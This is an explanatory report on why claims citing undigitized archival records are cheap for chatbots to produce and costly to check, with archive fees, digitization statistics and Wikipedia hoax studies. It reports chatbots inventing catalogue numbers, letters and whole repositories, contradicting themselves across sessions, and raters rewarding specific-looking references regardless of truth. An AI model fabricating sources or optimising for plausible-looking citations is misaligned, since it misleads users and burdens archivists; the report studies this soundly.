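# Checking AI claims when the evidence is in undigitized archives

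## What makes a claim cheap to produce and costly to check?

Archives keep the unpublished papers of governments, courts, firms and families. Most of these papers exist only as a single copy in a box. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will still answer questions about them. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the customs service in early Victorian Bristol and gets this reply: "In March 1846 the Collector dismissed a junior clerk, Thomas Pell, for altering the tonnage book. The letter reporting it to London is in box 212 of the port's outgoing correspondence." The clerk, the letter and the box are invented for this example.

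An archival claim is a statement like this one, whose truth depends on the contents of an unpublished record in an archive. A model can produce it in a second or two. Checking it means working out which archive holds the port's letters, getting access to box 212 (or paying someone who has it), and reading 1840s handwriting. The labour, fees and waiting time make up the claim's verification cost. When this is far greater than the cost of producing the claim, there is a verification cost asymmetry. Whether the claim is true doesn't affect the cost of producing it. The chatbot could have spent the same fraction of a penny writing that the Collector promoted Pell, and the checker would still need to consult box 212.

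### The asymmetry can run either way

Writers on AI more often discuss the reverse case, work that is hard to do and easy to check. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) begins with sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. A website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a starker example from arithmetic. If someone is given only the product of two 1,000-digit prime numbers, finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. The security of the internet depends on that gap. Such a gap would help users of generative AI, since an unreliable tool does less harm when they can easily spot its bad answers.

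Other tasks take as much work to check as to do, or more. Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them, and that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. He cites Brandolini's law, the half-joking rule that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. A new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli") takes a moment to propose but years to test. Martin Monperrus describes the same imbalance in scientific publishing, where AI now writes a full paper in minutes and each submission takes reviewers hours.

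The claim about Pell, like the essay and the diet, is harder to check than to produce. There is less support than there seems to be for a general rule that checking is easier than doing, with such cases as exceptions. Much of the intuition for that rule comes from a class of problems that computer scientists call NP, roughly those whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are very hard to solve. But a problem only counts as NP if its solutions are quick to check, so the sudoku is no guide to problems outside the class, where checking can be harder than doing. For example, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

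However, someone who wants a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously stop or that comes without a proof. Large primes show why this works. If you told a stranger that a 2,000-digit number is the product of exactly two primes, they would have to factor it to be sure. The check is easy if you supply the two primes as evidence along with the claim.

A box number gives the location where the proof should be, but it doesn't supply the proof. A strict reader could still apply the send-it-back rule and reject every archival claim that arrives without an image of the page. That would be safe, but it would also reject most true archival claims, because most pages have no image to attach. A wrong box number doesn't prove a claim false either. If box 212 holds no letter about Pell, an archivist may have renumbered the boxes, or a past reader may have put the letter back in the wrong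 one. One letter is enough to confirm the claim, but refuting it could mean reading the whole series.

### Five conditions for easy checking

Wei's interest in all this is practical. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better attempts, so it needs some way of telling which attempts are better. Hence Wei's "verifier's law": the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Five properties make a task easy to verify in this sense:

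1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely (low noise).
5. It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse (continuous reward).

The claim about Pell does well on the first criterion. Two people reading the letter together would nearly always agree on whether it reports a dismissal, though bad handwriting or a word like "discharged", which might mean something milder, could cause disagreement. The claim fails completely on speed unless the letter is already online. It does almost as badly on scale. One visit can settle every claim about box 212, but the chatbot's next hundred answers may cite a hundred other boxes in a dozen towns.

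The fourth condition, noise, is awkward to apply. A checker who has the letter can check the claim with hardly any noise. A checker without it has to rely on what is on the screen, such as whether the story suits the period and whether the reference looks real. Those signs are weak evidence of truth, and a model can learn to produce them. The same claim is therefore low-noise for one checker and high-noise for another, which suggests that the condition depends as much on the checker's access to the letter as on the task.

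On the fifth point, a single claim is usually either true or false, though it can be partly right, for example if it names the right clerk but the wrong year. Wei points out that most benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, are also pass-or-fail, and that averaging over many examples gives a graded score. But averaging requires many checked claims, which are hard to accumulate when checking is slow.

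Preparation can make a claim easier to check. A competition problem in mathematics becomes trivial to check once the checker has the answer key, and a good set of tests does the same for code that would be tedious to read. Wei calls this front-loading the research. For the Bristol letters, the answer key would be a complete, searchable online transcription. Checking the claim about Pell would then take a minute, but somebody would first have to photograph and read every letter. This moves the work from the checker to whoever prepares the key, and it is worthwhile only if enough people later ask about those letters. A partial key helps less. Wei gives the example of a request to name a Dutch soccer player, where a list of famous players speeds up checking but obscure names still have to be looked up. Similarly, a printed staff list for the customs service might confirm that Bristol employed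 a Thomas Pell in 1846 without showing how he came to leave.

### Where the rater comes in

In AI, oversight means people checking what a system does and correcting it. Much of it happens during training, and one widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. The developer has the model write two or more answers to the same question, and a rater, a person paid to compare or score such answers, marks the better one. Raters can't judge all the answers that training requires, so the developer uses their ratings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

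No step in that sequence requires anyone to open box 212. If raters like the reply about Pell for being specific and having a reference, the reward model will tend to score specific, referenced replies highly, and the main model will produce more of them, whether or not the letters exist. Developers don't need raters when software can grade the answer, as it can for code that comes with tests. But software can't check an archival claim any better than a rater can unless it already has access to the text of the record.

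### Five states of a record

Whether the text is accessible depends on what the archive has done with the record. In this report, a digitized record is one that the archive has scanned so that people can view an image of it remotely. A transcribed record is one that people or software have turned into machine-readable text. A finding aid is an archive's description of a collection, usually by box or folder and seldom by document.

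| State of the record | What a checker at a desk can do about Pell |
|---|---|
| Searchable text online | Search for the name, read the passage, compare it with the image |
| Scanned but not transcribed | Page through the images and read the handwriting, with no word search |
| Catalogued but not scanned | Confirm that the box exists and that its dates fit, then order a copy or send someone |
| Held but not described | Write to an archivist and hope; an empty search result proves nothing |
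| Closed or lost | Apply for access, or look for a copy or a mention elsewhere |

The vast majority of the holdings fall below the second row. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) holds the equivalent of more than 13 billion pages on paper, film and other analogue formats. By the end of fiscal 2025, it had put 455 million pages online, or about 3.5%, according to NARA's *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report*. People can see most of the rest only by visiting a research room or ordering a reproduction. In Britain, The National Archives says "over 5%" of its holdings are available online. It gives no unit for that figure, which might refer to pages or files, so the comparison is rough.

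The chance that a given claim can be checked from a desk differs somewhat from both numbers, because archives tend to scan what people ask for. The British 5% includes wills, census returns and soldiers' records, and part of it is on commercial sites that usually charge. A claim about a soldier of 1916 therefore has better odds than average, and one about a customs clerk's dismissal probably has worse.

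A page can be online without being searchable. NARA reports that 88% of its digitized pages in PDF files now include text from optical character recognition, software that converts images of writing into text. This software works best on print, and handwriting usually needs separate treatment. For example, NARA worked with the genealogy organisation FamilySearch to add AI-extracted text for more than 2.3 million pages of Revolutionary War pension files. A search for "Pell" could miss an 1846 letter that is online but has been processed only with ordinary character recognition.

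In the third row, the catalogue can expose a crude error. If the port's correspondence stops at box 90, the reply about Pell is probably wrong. But a finding aid that lists "Outgoing letters, 1845–47" is equally consistent with the true and false versions of the claim. The National Archives warns readers that they can "never be sure what you will find until you see the record", and seeing a record that isn't online requires a visit to its building at Kew, in London.

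A rater who searches a catalogue for Pell and finds nothing has learned very little, because more records are undescribed than outsiders might expect. NARA has processed 89% of its unclassified holdings, meaning that staff have entered them in its inventory, catalogued them and put them in order for use, but the other 11% is still unprocessed. National Archives of Australia's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026) explains that a record needs an accurate description before anyone can find it in RecordSearch, the archives' online database. Its staff described and listed almost one million records in a single year, according to National Archives of Australia's *Annual Report 2024–25* (2025), out of a collection of more than 52 million items. Even well-known collections can be thinly described in places. The National Archives' *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) mentions "sparsely catalogued"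 records on the transatlantic slave trade, to which one research project has so far added 4,800 descriptions.

The last row combines two problems. Closure mostly affects modern records. Australian archivists can open a file in full, open it with exceptions or close it, and the exceptions may include the one passage a checker needs. In the United States, NARA says complex requests under the Freedom of Information Act can take up to eight years. Records that are already open can also be closed again. The British archive has a panel that decides whether information in open records should stay open, and it handled 530 cases in 2025, so a footnote that could be checked when a historian wrote it may not be checkable now.

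Scanning records doesn't guarantee public access to them. The Dutch national archive planned to digitize some 485,000 files on people suspected of collaborating with the German occupiers and put them on the open internet. The country's privacy regulator issued a formal warning about the plan, according to the Raad van State (2026), the council that advises the Dutch government on legislation.

For a letter from 1846, the more likely problem is loss through damp, fire or a clear-out. Some records are only partly lost. When the Stasi, the East German secret police, fell, it left behind about 16,000 containers of torn-up documents, mostly sacks. By January 2026, archivists had pieced together about 1.74 million sheets by hand from about 600 of the containers, according to the Bundesregierung's *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (2026),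 a German government report to parliament. Nobody can now check whether a claim about a page in one of the unopened sacks is true.

The Stasi archive also shows how widely the rows of the table can differ within one collection. It holds about 1.4 billion pages of files and is among the better indexed collections anywhere for its staff, who can look up 97.6% of the material by a person's name. A rater in another country can see very little of it. By the end of 2025, the archive had systematically digitized 11.5 million pages, or 0.8%, and the public could read about 66,000 file pages online, roughly one in 21,000. The law generally keeps information about individuals out of the open catalogue.

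Some of this will improve, but not all archives aim for full coverage. NARA has committed to digitizing all its analogue holdings. Michael Hollmann of the German Federal Archives told a parliamentary committee that his archive has chosen a core of 10% to 30%, depending on the period, to scan on its own initiative, and will leave the rest for scanning on request or for the reading room (Hollmann (2026), in *Das kollektive Gedächtnis im digitalen Zeitalter*). Hollmann adds that people looking for a particular person have almost always had to commission a search or come in themselves, already knowing something about how archives work.

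## What does it take to check one claim in an archive?

Suppose the letter about Thomas Pell, if it exists, is held at The National Archives in Kew, and someone in Leeds wants to check whether the chatbot was right. This takes six steps.

| Step | Who can do it | What can happen remotely or by software |
|---|---|---|
| Resolve the reference | Anyone, if the reference is complete and current; otherwise an archivist | All of it, through the online catalogue or by email |
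| Search the finding aid | Anyone patient, though it helps to know how the office filed its letters | All of it; software can suggest likely series |
| Order the box | Anyone with a reader's ticket, or staff for a fee | The ordering, but someone has to handle the paper |
| Read the hand and the language | Someone practised in the script; a specialist for difficult hands | All of it once there is an image; software can draft a transcription |
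| Judge authenticity and context | Usually a specialist | Much of it, if there are also images of the neighbouring documents |
| Record the result | Whoever did the reading | All of it |

Handling the box is the only step that strictly requires a person in the building. That person may not be able to read and judge its contents, so a check can easily need two people.

### From a reference to a verdict

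Nobody could order a document using only the citation "Box 212 of the port's outgoing correspondence". Readers at Kew need a unique document reference, which they look up in the online catalogue, Discovery, according to The National Archives' *Booking a visit to view original documents*. The checker therefore has to work out which department created the letters, what the archive calls the series, and whether 212 is a current number, an old one or not a real one. If a reference doesn't lead to a document, users may have to look into its "administrative history", according to *Important notice* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs a heavily used research archive in Geneva. That probably means writing to an archivist who knows how the numbering has changed.

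Asking the chatbot whether the reference is real would be quicker, but its answer is unreliable. *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026) recounts an example. The historian Lorna Waddington asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938. ChatGPT pointed to an entry in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, and Waddington checked the diary and found the entry. In a later session, ChatGPT stated that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. Anyone who had used the second answer to check the first would have rejected a genuine reference.

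The next step is to consult the finding aid. The National Archives says its catalogue contains descriptions of records, not the records themselves. It says people can see around 7% of the records online, though elsewhere it gives the figure as "over 5%". A description usually covers a whole volume or box, largely for lack of money. A blog post from the Rockefeller Archive Center in New York State about a 2026 symposium links archivists' aversion to describing single items to chronic under-resourcing and a lack of technical expertise. The writer thinks AI may now make some item-level description affordable.

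Software already helps find likely places to look. Waddington reports learning of Japanese foreign ministry records through generative AI. But software can't find Pell if the catalogue doesn't mention the name.

A checker who can get to Kew can get a reader's ticket, order the box and read it there for free. Readers can order up to three documents at a time, and most of those stored on site arrive within an hour. The archive keeps other records in a salt mine in Cheshire and asks readers to order those at least four working days ahead. Someone working through a series can also place a bulk order of 20 to 40 documents. A reader who finds nothing in box 212 can therefore try 211 and 213 the same day, which a customer paying for a search by the quarter-hour may be reluctant to do.

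The existence of a copy can make it harder to see the original. Where a digital or microfilm copy exists, The National Archives won't bring out the paper unless the copy is illegible or the reader can show that the original contains something the copy doesn't. Digitization can also make records temporarily unavailable. ICRC's *Digitization of archives* says that an outside company is scanning various series away from Geneva, and that the reading room can't supply them until they return.

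Then somebody has to read the page. An English clerk's hand of the 1840s is manageable with some practice, but a Tudor court roll in abbreviated Latin takes real training. A customer who pays for a copy gets an image and still has to read it or find someone who can. The National Archives' *Record copying* says that the copying staff specialise in digitisation and "have no expert knowledge of what is contained within the documents". Handwriting-recognition software can produce a first draft, but the checker should compare at least the name, the date and the verb with the image, since the claim depends on them.

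The next step is to judge the document. Few people have ever had a reason to forge a routine office letter, so the main difficulty with a claim like this one is working out what the letter proves. If the Collector did write to London about Pell, the letter proves what the Collector told London, but not that Pell altered the tonnage book. A set of outgoing letters may also contain drafts that nobody sent. London may have replied in May ordering the port to take Pell back, and that reply would be in a different series. A checker who has paid for only one page won't know to look for the reply unless they know customs administration.

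Checking a claim can depend on recognising what a document is. In Waddington's third session with ChatGPT, it linked to what it described as a scholarly resource, but the file was a neo-Nazi edition of *Der Giftpilz*, with a preface honouring its publisher as a martyr. Waddington recognised it on opening the file, but suspects that a student or a colleague from another field might not have. This was a published book, but a reader can also fail to recognise a stray image of an archival page, which may have lost the heading or cover that identifies it.

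The last step is to record the result, which is easy to neglect. The London Archives' *Paid Document Research Service* sends customers a written report that lists every source the researcher checked, with a transcription or copy of what they found. The list matters most when the search fails, because "not in box 212" is of little use to the next person unless they know whether someone read the whole box or only the letters for March. A good record also distinguishes between a letter that contradicts the claim, a cited document that doesn't contain it (the claim then "fails verification", in Wikipedia's phrase), and a document that nobody could find.

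### What it costs

The person in Leeds can pay the archive to look. According to The National Archives' *Our paid search service*, the customer fills in a form, agrees with staff which documents they will search, and pays a quoted fee. Staff then search the documents and write a report if they find anything. The National Archives' *Our fees* lists a search at £38.95 per 15 minutes and a digital copy of a page up to A3 size at £1.52. All copying starts with a "page check", which costs £9.92. A member of staff looks at the document, checks whether the information can be located and whether the pages are fit to copy, and prepares a quote.

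The table applies those 2026 prices to four cases. The hours and page counts are assumptions.

| Case | Search | Page check | Copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact document known, one page wanted | none | £9.92 | £1.52 | £11.44 |
| Two hours' search, ten pages copied | £311.60 | £9.92 | £15.20 | £336.72 |
| Two hours' search, nothing found | £311.60 | none | none | £311.60 |
| No search, a 400-page volume copied to read at home | none | £9.92 | £608.00 | £617.92 |

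The second row is a reasonable estimate for checking the claim about Pell, because the archive couldn't use the chatbot's reference. Even if the chatbot's reply had cost a penny, the check would cost more than 33,000 times as much.

Nearly all of that price is for search time. If the chatbot had supplied a correct modern reference and the exact date of the letter, the copying staff could have gone straight to the page and the price would have been £11.44, saving the checker about £325 here. A wrong reference that looks just as good is worse than none, because it sends the checker to the wrong place first.

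Getting a copy of the page also takes about ten weeks if the archive has to search for it first. The archive aims to report on a search within 20 working days, not counting time spent clarifying the request or waiting for payment, and copying takes about 29 working days from start to finish. The written report might settle a simple claim without a copy, but the customer would then be relying on someone else's reading of the letter.

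Regulations under the Public Records Act set these fees to recover the cost of the service, so the search fee of £155.80 an hour is a rough guide to what the archive spends on an hour of searching, including overheads. The fee has risen quickly. In 2019 it was £24.35 per 15 minutes before VAT and £29.22 with VAT, according to The National Archives' *Summary of new prices effective from 1 February 2019* (2019). The current fee list doesn't state whether the £38.95 per 15 minutes includes VAT. If it doesn't, the two hours would cost £373.92 with VAT.

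The claim can be checked for less. According to The National Archives' *Paying for research*, anyone can read documents at Kew free of charge, and independent researchers often charge less than the archive. A retired customs historian living in Richmond could check the claim in an afternoon and spend only a bus fare, although the time should be counted too. Other archives also charge less than Kew. The London Archives charges £86 an hour, including VAT and the writing of the report, with a limit of two and a half hours per application and a wait of about four weeks. Historic England's *Archive price list* gave £56.40 an hour until June 2025, and West Sussex Record Office's *Research service* has listed £36. Two hours in West Sussex would cost £72, which is less than a quarter of the price at Kew but still many times the $7.50 or so that checking a claim on the web costs by one estimate.

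A checker has to pay the rates of whichever archive holds the letter. The cost per claim can be lower when several claims concern the same records. A historian writing a book about the port would check dozens of letters on one trip and might spend only a few pounds on each. The prices above are for a claim that comes up on its own, as a chatbot's claims usually do.

### A search that finds nothing

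In the table, a failed search costs slightly less than a successful one, but only the successful search settles the claim. The National Archives keeps the search fee even if it doesn't hold the record, because the fee is for the time spent searching.

After a failed search, how hard a conclusion is to establish depends on its wording. "There is no such letter in box 212" is easy to establish, because one person can read one box. "There is no such letter" is much harder, because the letter may be misfiled, undescribed or in another archive. "The Collector didn't dismiss Pell" is harder still, because the port could have dismissed a clerk without writing to London. Nottinghamshire Archives' *Enquiry and Research Service Charges Guidance* similarly warns customers that the information may never have been recorded, may be in the records of a different parish or county, or may have been lost with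 the records themselves.

Some made-up numbers show how slowly doubt goes away. Say there is a 50% chance that the letter exists and, if it does, a 60% chance that it is in box 212. The checker reads the whole box and finds nothing. The chance that the letter exists is now

(0.5 × 0.4) ÷ (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

A second search through the neighbouring boxes and the London end of the correspondence might cover half of the remaining places where the letter could be. If that search also fails, the chance drops to about 17%. Each round takes at least as much effort as the one before and lowers the chance by less. Finding the letter at any point would have raised the chance to nearly 100%.

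The starting chance matters a great deal, and chatbots have changed it. Emilia Marcyk, who heads reference services at the Michigan State University Libraries, used to be fairly sure that any citation a reader sent in existed somewhere, even if it was hard to get at (WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references*). If the starting chance is 98% instead of 50%, the chance is still about 95% after the same failed search of box 212, and it makes sense to keep looking. If it starts at 50%, a busy archivist might reasonably stop. Marcyk was talking about published articles, but the same reasoning should hold for letters. One difference is that Marcyk can say where an article ought to be and report that it isn't there, while a letter could be in more places.

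A checker can sometimes find direct evidence against a claim instead of relying on the absence of records. If a staff register lists Pell as a clerk in good standing in 1848, that single document is strong evidence against the claim. Some series are also easier to search completely than others. A bound letter-book with numbered entries and a contemporary index lets a reader say with some confidence that the Collector sent no letter about Pell that month, but a box of loose papers doesn't. The effort needed to refute a claim therefore varies much more than the effort needed to confirm one, and it is hard to know in advance which kind of series the checker will find.

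The archive may not accept the job. The National Archives' search service excludes "speculative information within unidentified documents", and the copying service requires a reasonable expectation that the chosen document contains the information. If the chatbot has invented box 212, there is no identified document to search, and the customer can't meet the condition. This makes false claims with the vaguest references the hardest to pay someone to check.

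### Requests for records that never existed

A fabricated reference is a citation to a record or publication that doesn't exist. Each time one reaches an archive, the staff have to prove that the cited item doesn't exist. There seems to be no count of how many fabricated references reach archives, so the nearest thing to a measure comes from published research.

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers in four collections. They searched for each title in two large indexes of scholarship and, if that failed, in Google Scholar. Some genuine references always fail to match, because of a misprint or an obscure journal, so the researchers used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase since then as invented references. By August 2025 the increase ranged from 0.21%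 of references in a collection of biology preprints to 1.91% in one covering social science, law and the humanities. They estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend held to the end of the year. Among biology preprints that later came out in journals, 85% of the unmatched references got past editors and reviewers into the published version.

These figures concern published literature and don't give a rate for archival references. Zhao and colleagues think science is probably the best case for catching invented references, because it is so well indexed, and they expect other fields to do worse. Their method also couldn't work in an archive. It depends on nearly every real article having an entry somewhere, so that a missing entry suggests the article was invented. Most real letters have no entry of their own, so the same test would reject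 huge numbers of genuine references to individual letters and couldn't distinguish them from invented ones.

Librarians have a similar advantage when checking articles. A column in Information Today, a trade magazine for librarians, recommends searching Google Scholar for the exact title, but warns that invented citations turn up there too. The letter about Pell can't be checked this way because it has no title.

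The evidence about archives comes mainly from notices, interviews and blog posts. The ICRC warns in a notice that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that chatbots have sent people to the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository", which has never existed. The ICRC goes too far when it says that generative AI always produces an answer, since models do sometimes decline. It also assures readers that a reference nobody can find doesn't mean it is withholding information, which an archive wouldn't have needed to say a few years ago. An organisation with files on prisoners and wars has good reason to worry about that suspicion, which is hard to dispel because the only proof would be the missing document.

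The only number from an institution with archival holdings comes from the Library of Virginia. Sarah Falls, who runs its services for researchers, told Vergano that the library estimates 15% of the reference questions it gets by email are now ChatGPT-generated. She said only that "some" of those include invented citations, both to published works and to unique primary sources, so the share of emailed questions with a fabricated archival reference must be smaller than 15%, and could be much smaller. It is also unclear how the library recognises a question that ChatGPT wrote. Falls said that for the staff it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

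Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, which specialises in business history, has had a more mixed experience. In *AI for Archival Research?*, its reference archivist, McQuirter (2026), describes a sharp increase in requests that researchers have put together with chatbots. McQuirter welcomes the fact that some come from people who might never have noticed Hagley otherwise. But the chatbots also list items that don't exist, along with new acquisitions that staff haven't processed yet. A researcher who asks for an unprocessed collection has a true reference but still can't see the papers, so from the outside the result looks the same as if the collection didn't exist.

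Systematic study of the problem has barely begun. In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa conclude that AI is shifting librarians' work towards checking and correcting plausible but wrong information. Their evidence is 19 Reddit comments from library workers, only some of whom work in archives. The comments suggest that the complaint isn't peculiar to Virginia or Michigan, but they can't show how common it is or how many hours the checking takes. In June 2026 thirty archivists, scholars and technologists met in Ann Arbor to discuss AI and archival reference work. The organisers acknowledged in their announcement, Bentley Historical Library's *Archivists in the Loop*, that the effects hadn't been fully explored. Courtney, Farrell and Johnston (2026) summarise the meeting's themes and recommendations in the resulting report, *Archivists in the Loop*,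 published that November. The report is a useful record of what practitioners are worried about, but the thirty invited participants aren't a representative sample of the profession.

So far, archives have mostly passed some of the checking back to the person asking. Hagley asks researchers to check anything a chatbot has told them against Hagley's own databases before they write in. The ICRC points people to its online catalogue and to published scholarship that cites its records. The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to vet their sources and to disclose when a reference came from AI. These requests take archives little effort and should catch the crudest inventions. They won't catch an invented letter attributed to a real box, because the catalogue entry for the box will look exactly as the researcher expects.

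The Library of Virginia also expected to tell users that it must limit the time its staff spend verifying information. A small reference team probably has little choice, but the limit will also affect people with genuine references. Someone whose grandmother copied down a box number in 1962, before the archive renumbered the series, needs the same patient search as someone with an invented letter. Under a time limit, staff may tell both that they couldn't find the item.

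## What has Wikipedia learned about checking citations?

Archives are only starting to deal with references that the person asking has never looked up. Wikipedia has had this problem since it began in 2001, because anyone can edit it, including people who cite books they have never opened. Its volunteers have argued about footnotes ever since, and researchers have measured how well the volunteers catch mistakes.

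### Who has to prove what

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires an inline citation, meaning a footnote attached to the words it supports, for every quotation and for any statement that somebody has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must be reliable and directly support the statement. The burden of proof falls on the editor who adds or restores the statement. Other editors can delete a challenged statement that has no footnote without showing that it is false.

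This keeps the work manageable, since deleting an uncited sentence takes a few seconds, but it protects less against a bad footnote. The editor has to name a source but doesn't have to supply a copy of the page, so most of the work of checking a plausible footnote falls back on whoever doubts it, who must find the source and read it.

Wikipedia's essay on offline sources, which explains the policy but isn't a rule itself, treats printed books and paper journals as just as valid as websites. If editors could use only online sources, articles on subjects like the Victorian customs service would suffer. But few editors can consult any particular out-of-print book. Editors who can't get a source can ask at the *WikiProject Resource Exchange*, where volunteers who have it try to send the relevant document.

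Wikipedia also expects its sources to be published, which keeps out most claims that cite archival documents directly. An editor couldn't normally cite the letter about Thomas Pell, but could cite a historian's book that quoted it. Wikipedia's experience comes mainly from sources that exist in many copies. Checks that fail there because the book is hard to get will probably fail more often when the only copy of a source is in an archive.

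### How errors survive

In late 2007 the philosopher P. D. Magnus tested how quickly Wikipedia editors correct small errors by planting 36 invented statements in articles about philosophers (Magnus 2008, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*). Within 48 hours editors had removed 15 of them and marked another three as needing a citation, according to the raw data in Magnus's *Fibs in the Wikipedia*. They left the other 18 alone. About half of the removals came within roughly two hours.

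Few of the removals seem to have come from someone checking a source. Anderson (2008), in *48 Hours on Wikipedia*, notes that editors on "vandal patrol" fixed 20–25% of the fibs. These editors find one suspicious change and then go through the same user's other additions. One removed the fibs about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Thomas Aquinas one after another, all within 45 minutes of their appearing. The editor who removed a fib about Heidegger objected that it was trivial, not that it was false. A claim that David Hume wrestled with sportsmen in Bristol lasted past the 48 hours. It got a "citation needed" label only because someone came to clean up after a vandal defaced the same article.

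Several of the fibs were about papers few people could consult. Magnus wrote that Kant's poems had circulated in manuscript, that Jeremy Bentham had left unpublished dialogues between a boy and a tiger, and that the logician A. N. Prior had drafted a book that was now lost. Of the eight fibs about letters, manuscripts or lost works, six survived untouched, compared with 12 of the other 28. That difference could easily be chance, though it is what we would expect if people tend to pass over what they can't check. The manuscript fibs were also duller than the one about Hegel running naked through the foyer of a house, which may be why editors left them alone.

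Magnus repeated the experiment 15 years later and got similar results (*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later*, 2023). The fibs in the original list had no footnotes, so editors could delete them under the burden-of-proof rule without doing any research. A fib with a respectable footnote would probably be harder to remove.

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, studied 21,218 English Wikipedia articles about things that don't exist. An editor had flagged each one as a hoax, and the community had then deleted it. Trusted volunteers look at 80% of new articles within an hour of their creation. Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of that first look, 92% within a day and 96% within a month. One hoax in a hundred lasted for more than a year.

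A Wikipedia hoax that survived its first day had an even chance of lasting at least another month and an 18% chance of lasting at least another year. The longer a hoax had survived, the more likely it was to keep surviving. A likely reason is that editors concentrate on checking new pages, and nobody in particular is responsible for checking older ones. An article about an invented war called the Bicholim conflict held Wikipedia's "good article" status for about five years.

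These figures make Wikipedia look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out any hoax that nobody has found. They also leave out false facts in mostly accurate articles, which Kumar and colleagues couldn't study systematically because editors have no way of tagging a single fact as false. A bad archival claim would usually be an error of this kind, like a false sentence about Pell in an otherwise accurate article on the port of Bristol.

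The same researchers also tested whether people can recognise a hoax by reading it. Participants saw pairs of articles, one real and one a hoax, and couldn't search the web or follow links. They picked the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, and tended to trust articles that were well formatted. A computer program reached 86% on the same pairs, partly by using information from outside the article, such as how many other articles had mentioned the subject and what else its creator had edited. A rater judging the reply about Pell is in much the same position as the participants, with only the text to go on.

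Hoaxes can last even longer when the sources are in a language that few editors read. Sixth Tone's *She Spent a Decade Writing Fake Russian History. Wikipedia Just Noticed* describes how an editor called Zhemao wrote 206 articles for Chinese Wikipedia and contributed to hundreds more. Over more than ten years, this work came to several million words, much of it about invented medieval Russian wars and princes. Zhemao posed as an expert on Russian history and used at least four accounts that lent each other credibility.

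Some footnotes in Zhemao's articles cited works that didn't exist, such as a Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's 29-volume history of Russia. The Russian original is real. Volunteers checked that sources were present but assumed in good faith that the obscure ones supported the text, and one volunteer gave Zhemao an award.

Yifan, a fantasy novelist, exposed the hoax in 2022 after reading about a great silver mine at Kashin that had supposedly employed 30,000 slaves. Yifan noticed that the Russian articles on the same events were shorter or missing, and that a footnote about medieval mining methods cited a paper on automated mining in the 21st century. Yifan could find both clues without visiting an archive. If Zhemao had cited a box in a provincial Russian archive for the mining methods, Yifan would have lost the second clue, though the missing Russian articles would still have looked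 odd.

People may not check a citation even when the evidence is easy to find. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* describes research showing that editors took a median of nearly four years to correct citations to scientific papers that journals had later retracted, although the median was 228 days in the physical sciences. Journals usually announce retractions online, so difficulty finding the evidence can't explain most of the delay; nobody had gone back to look. Putting more records online would make checks easier, but someone would still need a reason to make them.

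### What Wiki Education found

Chatbots have made it much easier to produce text with plausible footnotes. Wiki Education is a non-profit whose programmes, mostly for university students, bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes what happened when the organisation checked its participants' work.

Wiki Education's chief technology officer, Sage Ross, listed all 3,078 new articles from its programmes since 2022 and ran them through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them (5.8%), all from after the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles and comparing them with their sources.

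Only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had fake sources, though Wiki Education's staff had expected to find many. The others cited real and relevant works. But more than two-thirds of the flagged articles failed verification, meaning the information wasn't in the cited source. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault. Wiki Education points out that such a sentence could still be true.

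Anyone who policed AI only by checking that each cited work existed would have passed about 93% of these articles. Looking up a box in an archive's catalogue has the same weakness, because it doesn't show whether the documents inside support the claim.

Wiki Education doesn't report how many hours the review took. If half the staff was eight people and each spent half of a working month on it, the review would have taken about 640 hours, or just over three and a half hours per article. The sources were published ones that a university library can often supply. The organisation says the clean-up took far longer than the contributors had probably spent creating the articles. It also concluded that its staff could have researched and written articles themselves in less time than it takes to verify AI-written ones.

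Evidence that a footnote is bad doesn't always settle what should happen to an article. Wiki Education staff moved some recent articles back to private drafts, cut others down to a few lines and proposed some for deletion. Other Wikipedia editors cancelled several of the proposed deletions, even where Wiki Education considered the content wholly invented.

The study has two large gaps. Staff checked only the flagged articles, so nobody knows how many of the other 2,900 would have failed. The study also had no baseline of articles that people wrote unaided. Students misread books and attach footnotes to the wrong sentence too, so without one we can't tell how much worse the chatbots were. The reviewers also knew that Pangram had flagged every article they were checking, which may have made them stricter. Even so, ordinary carelessness seems unlikely to explain articles in which almost every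 footnote fails.

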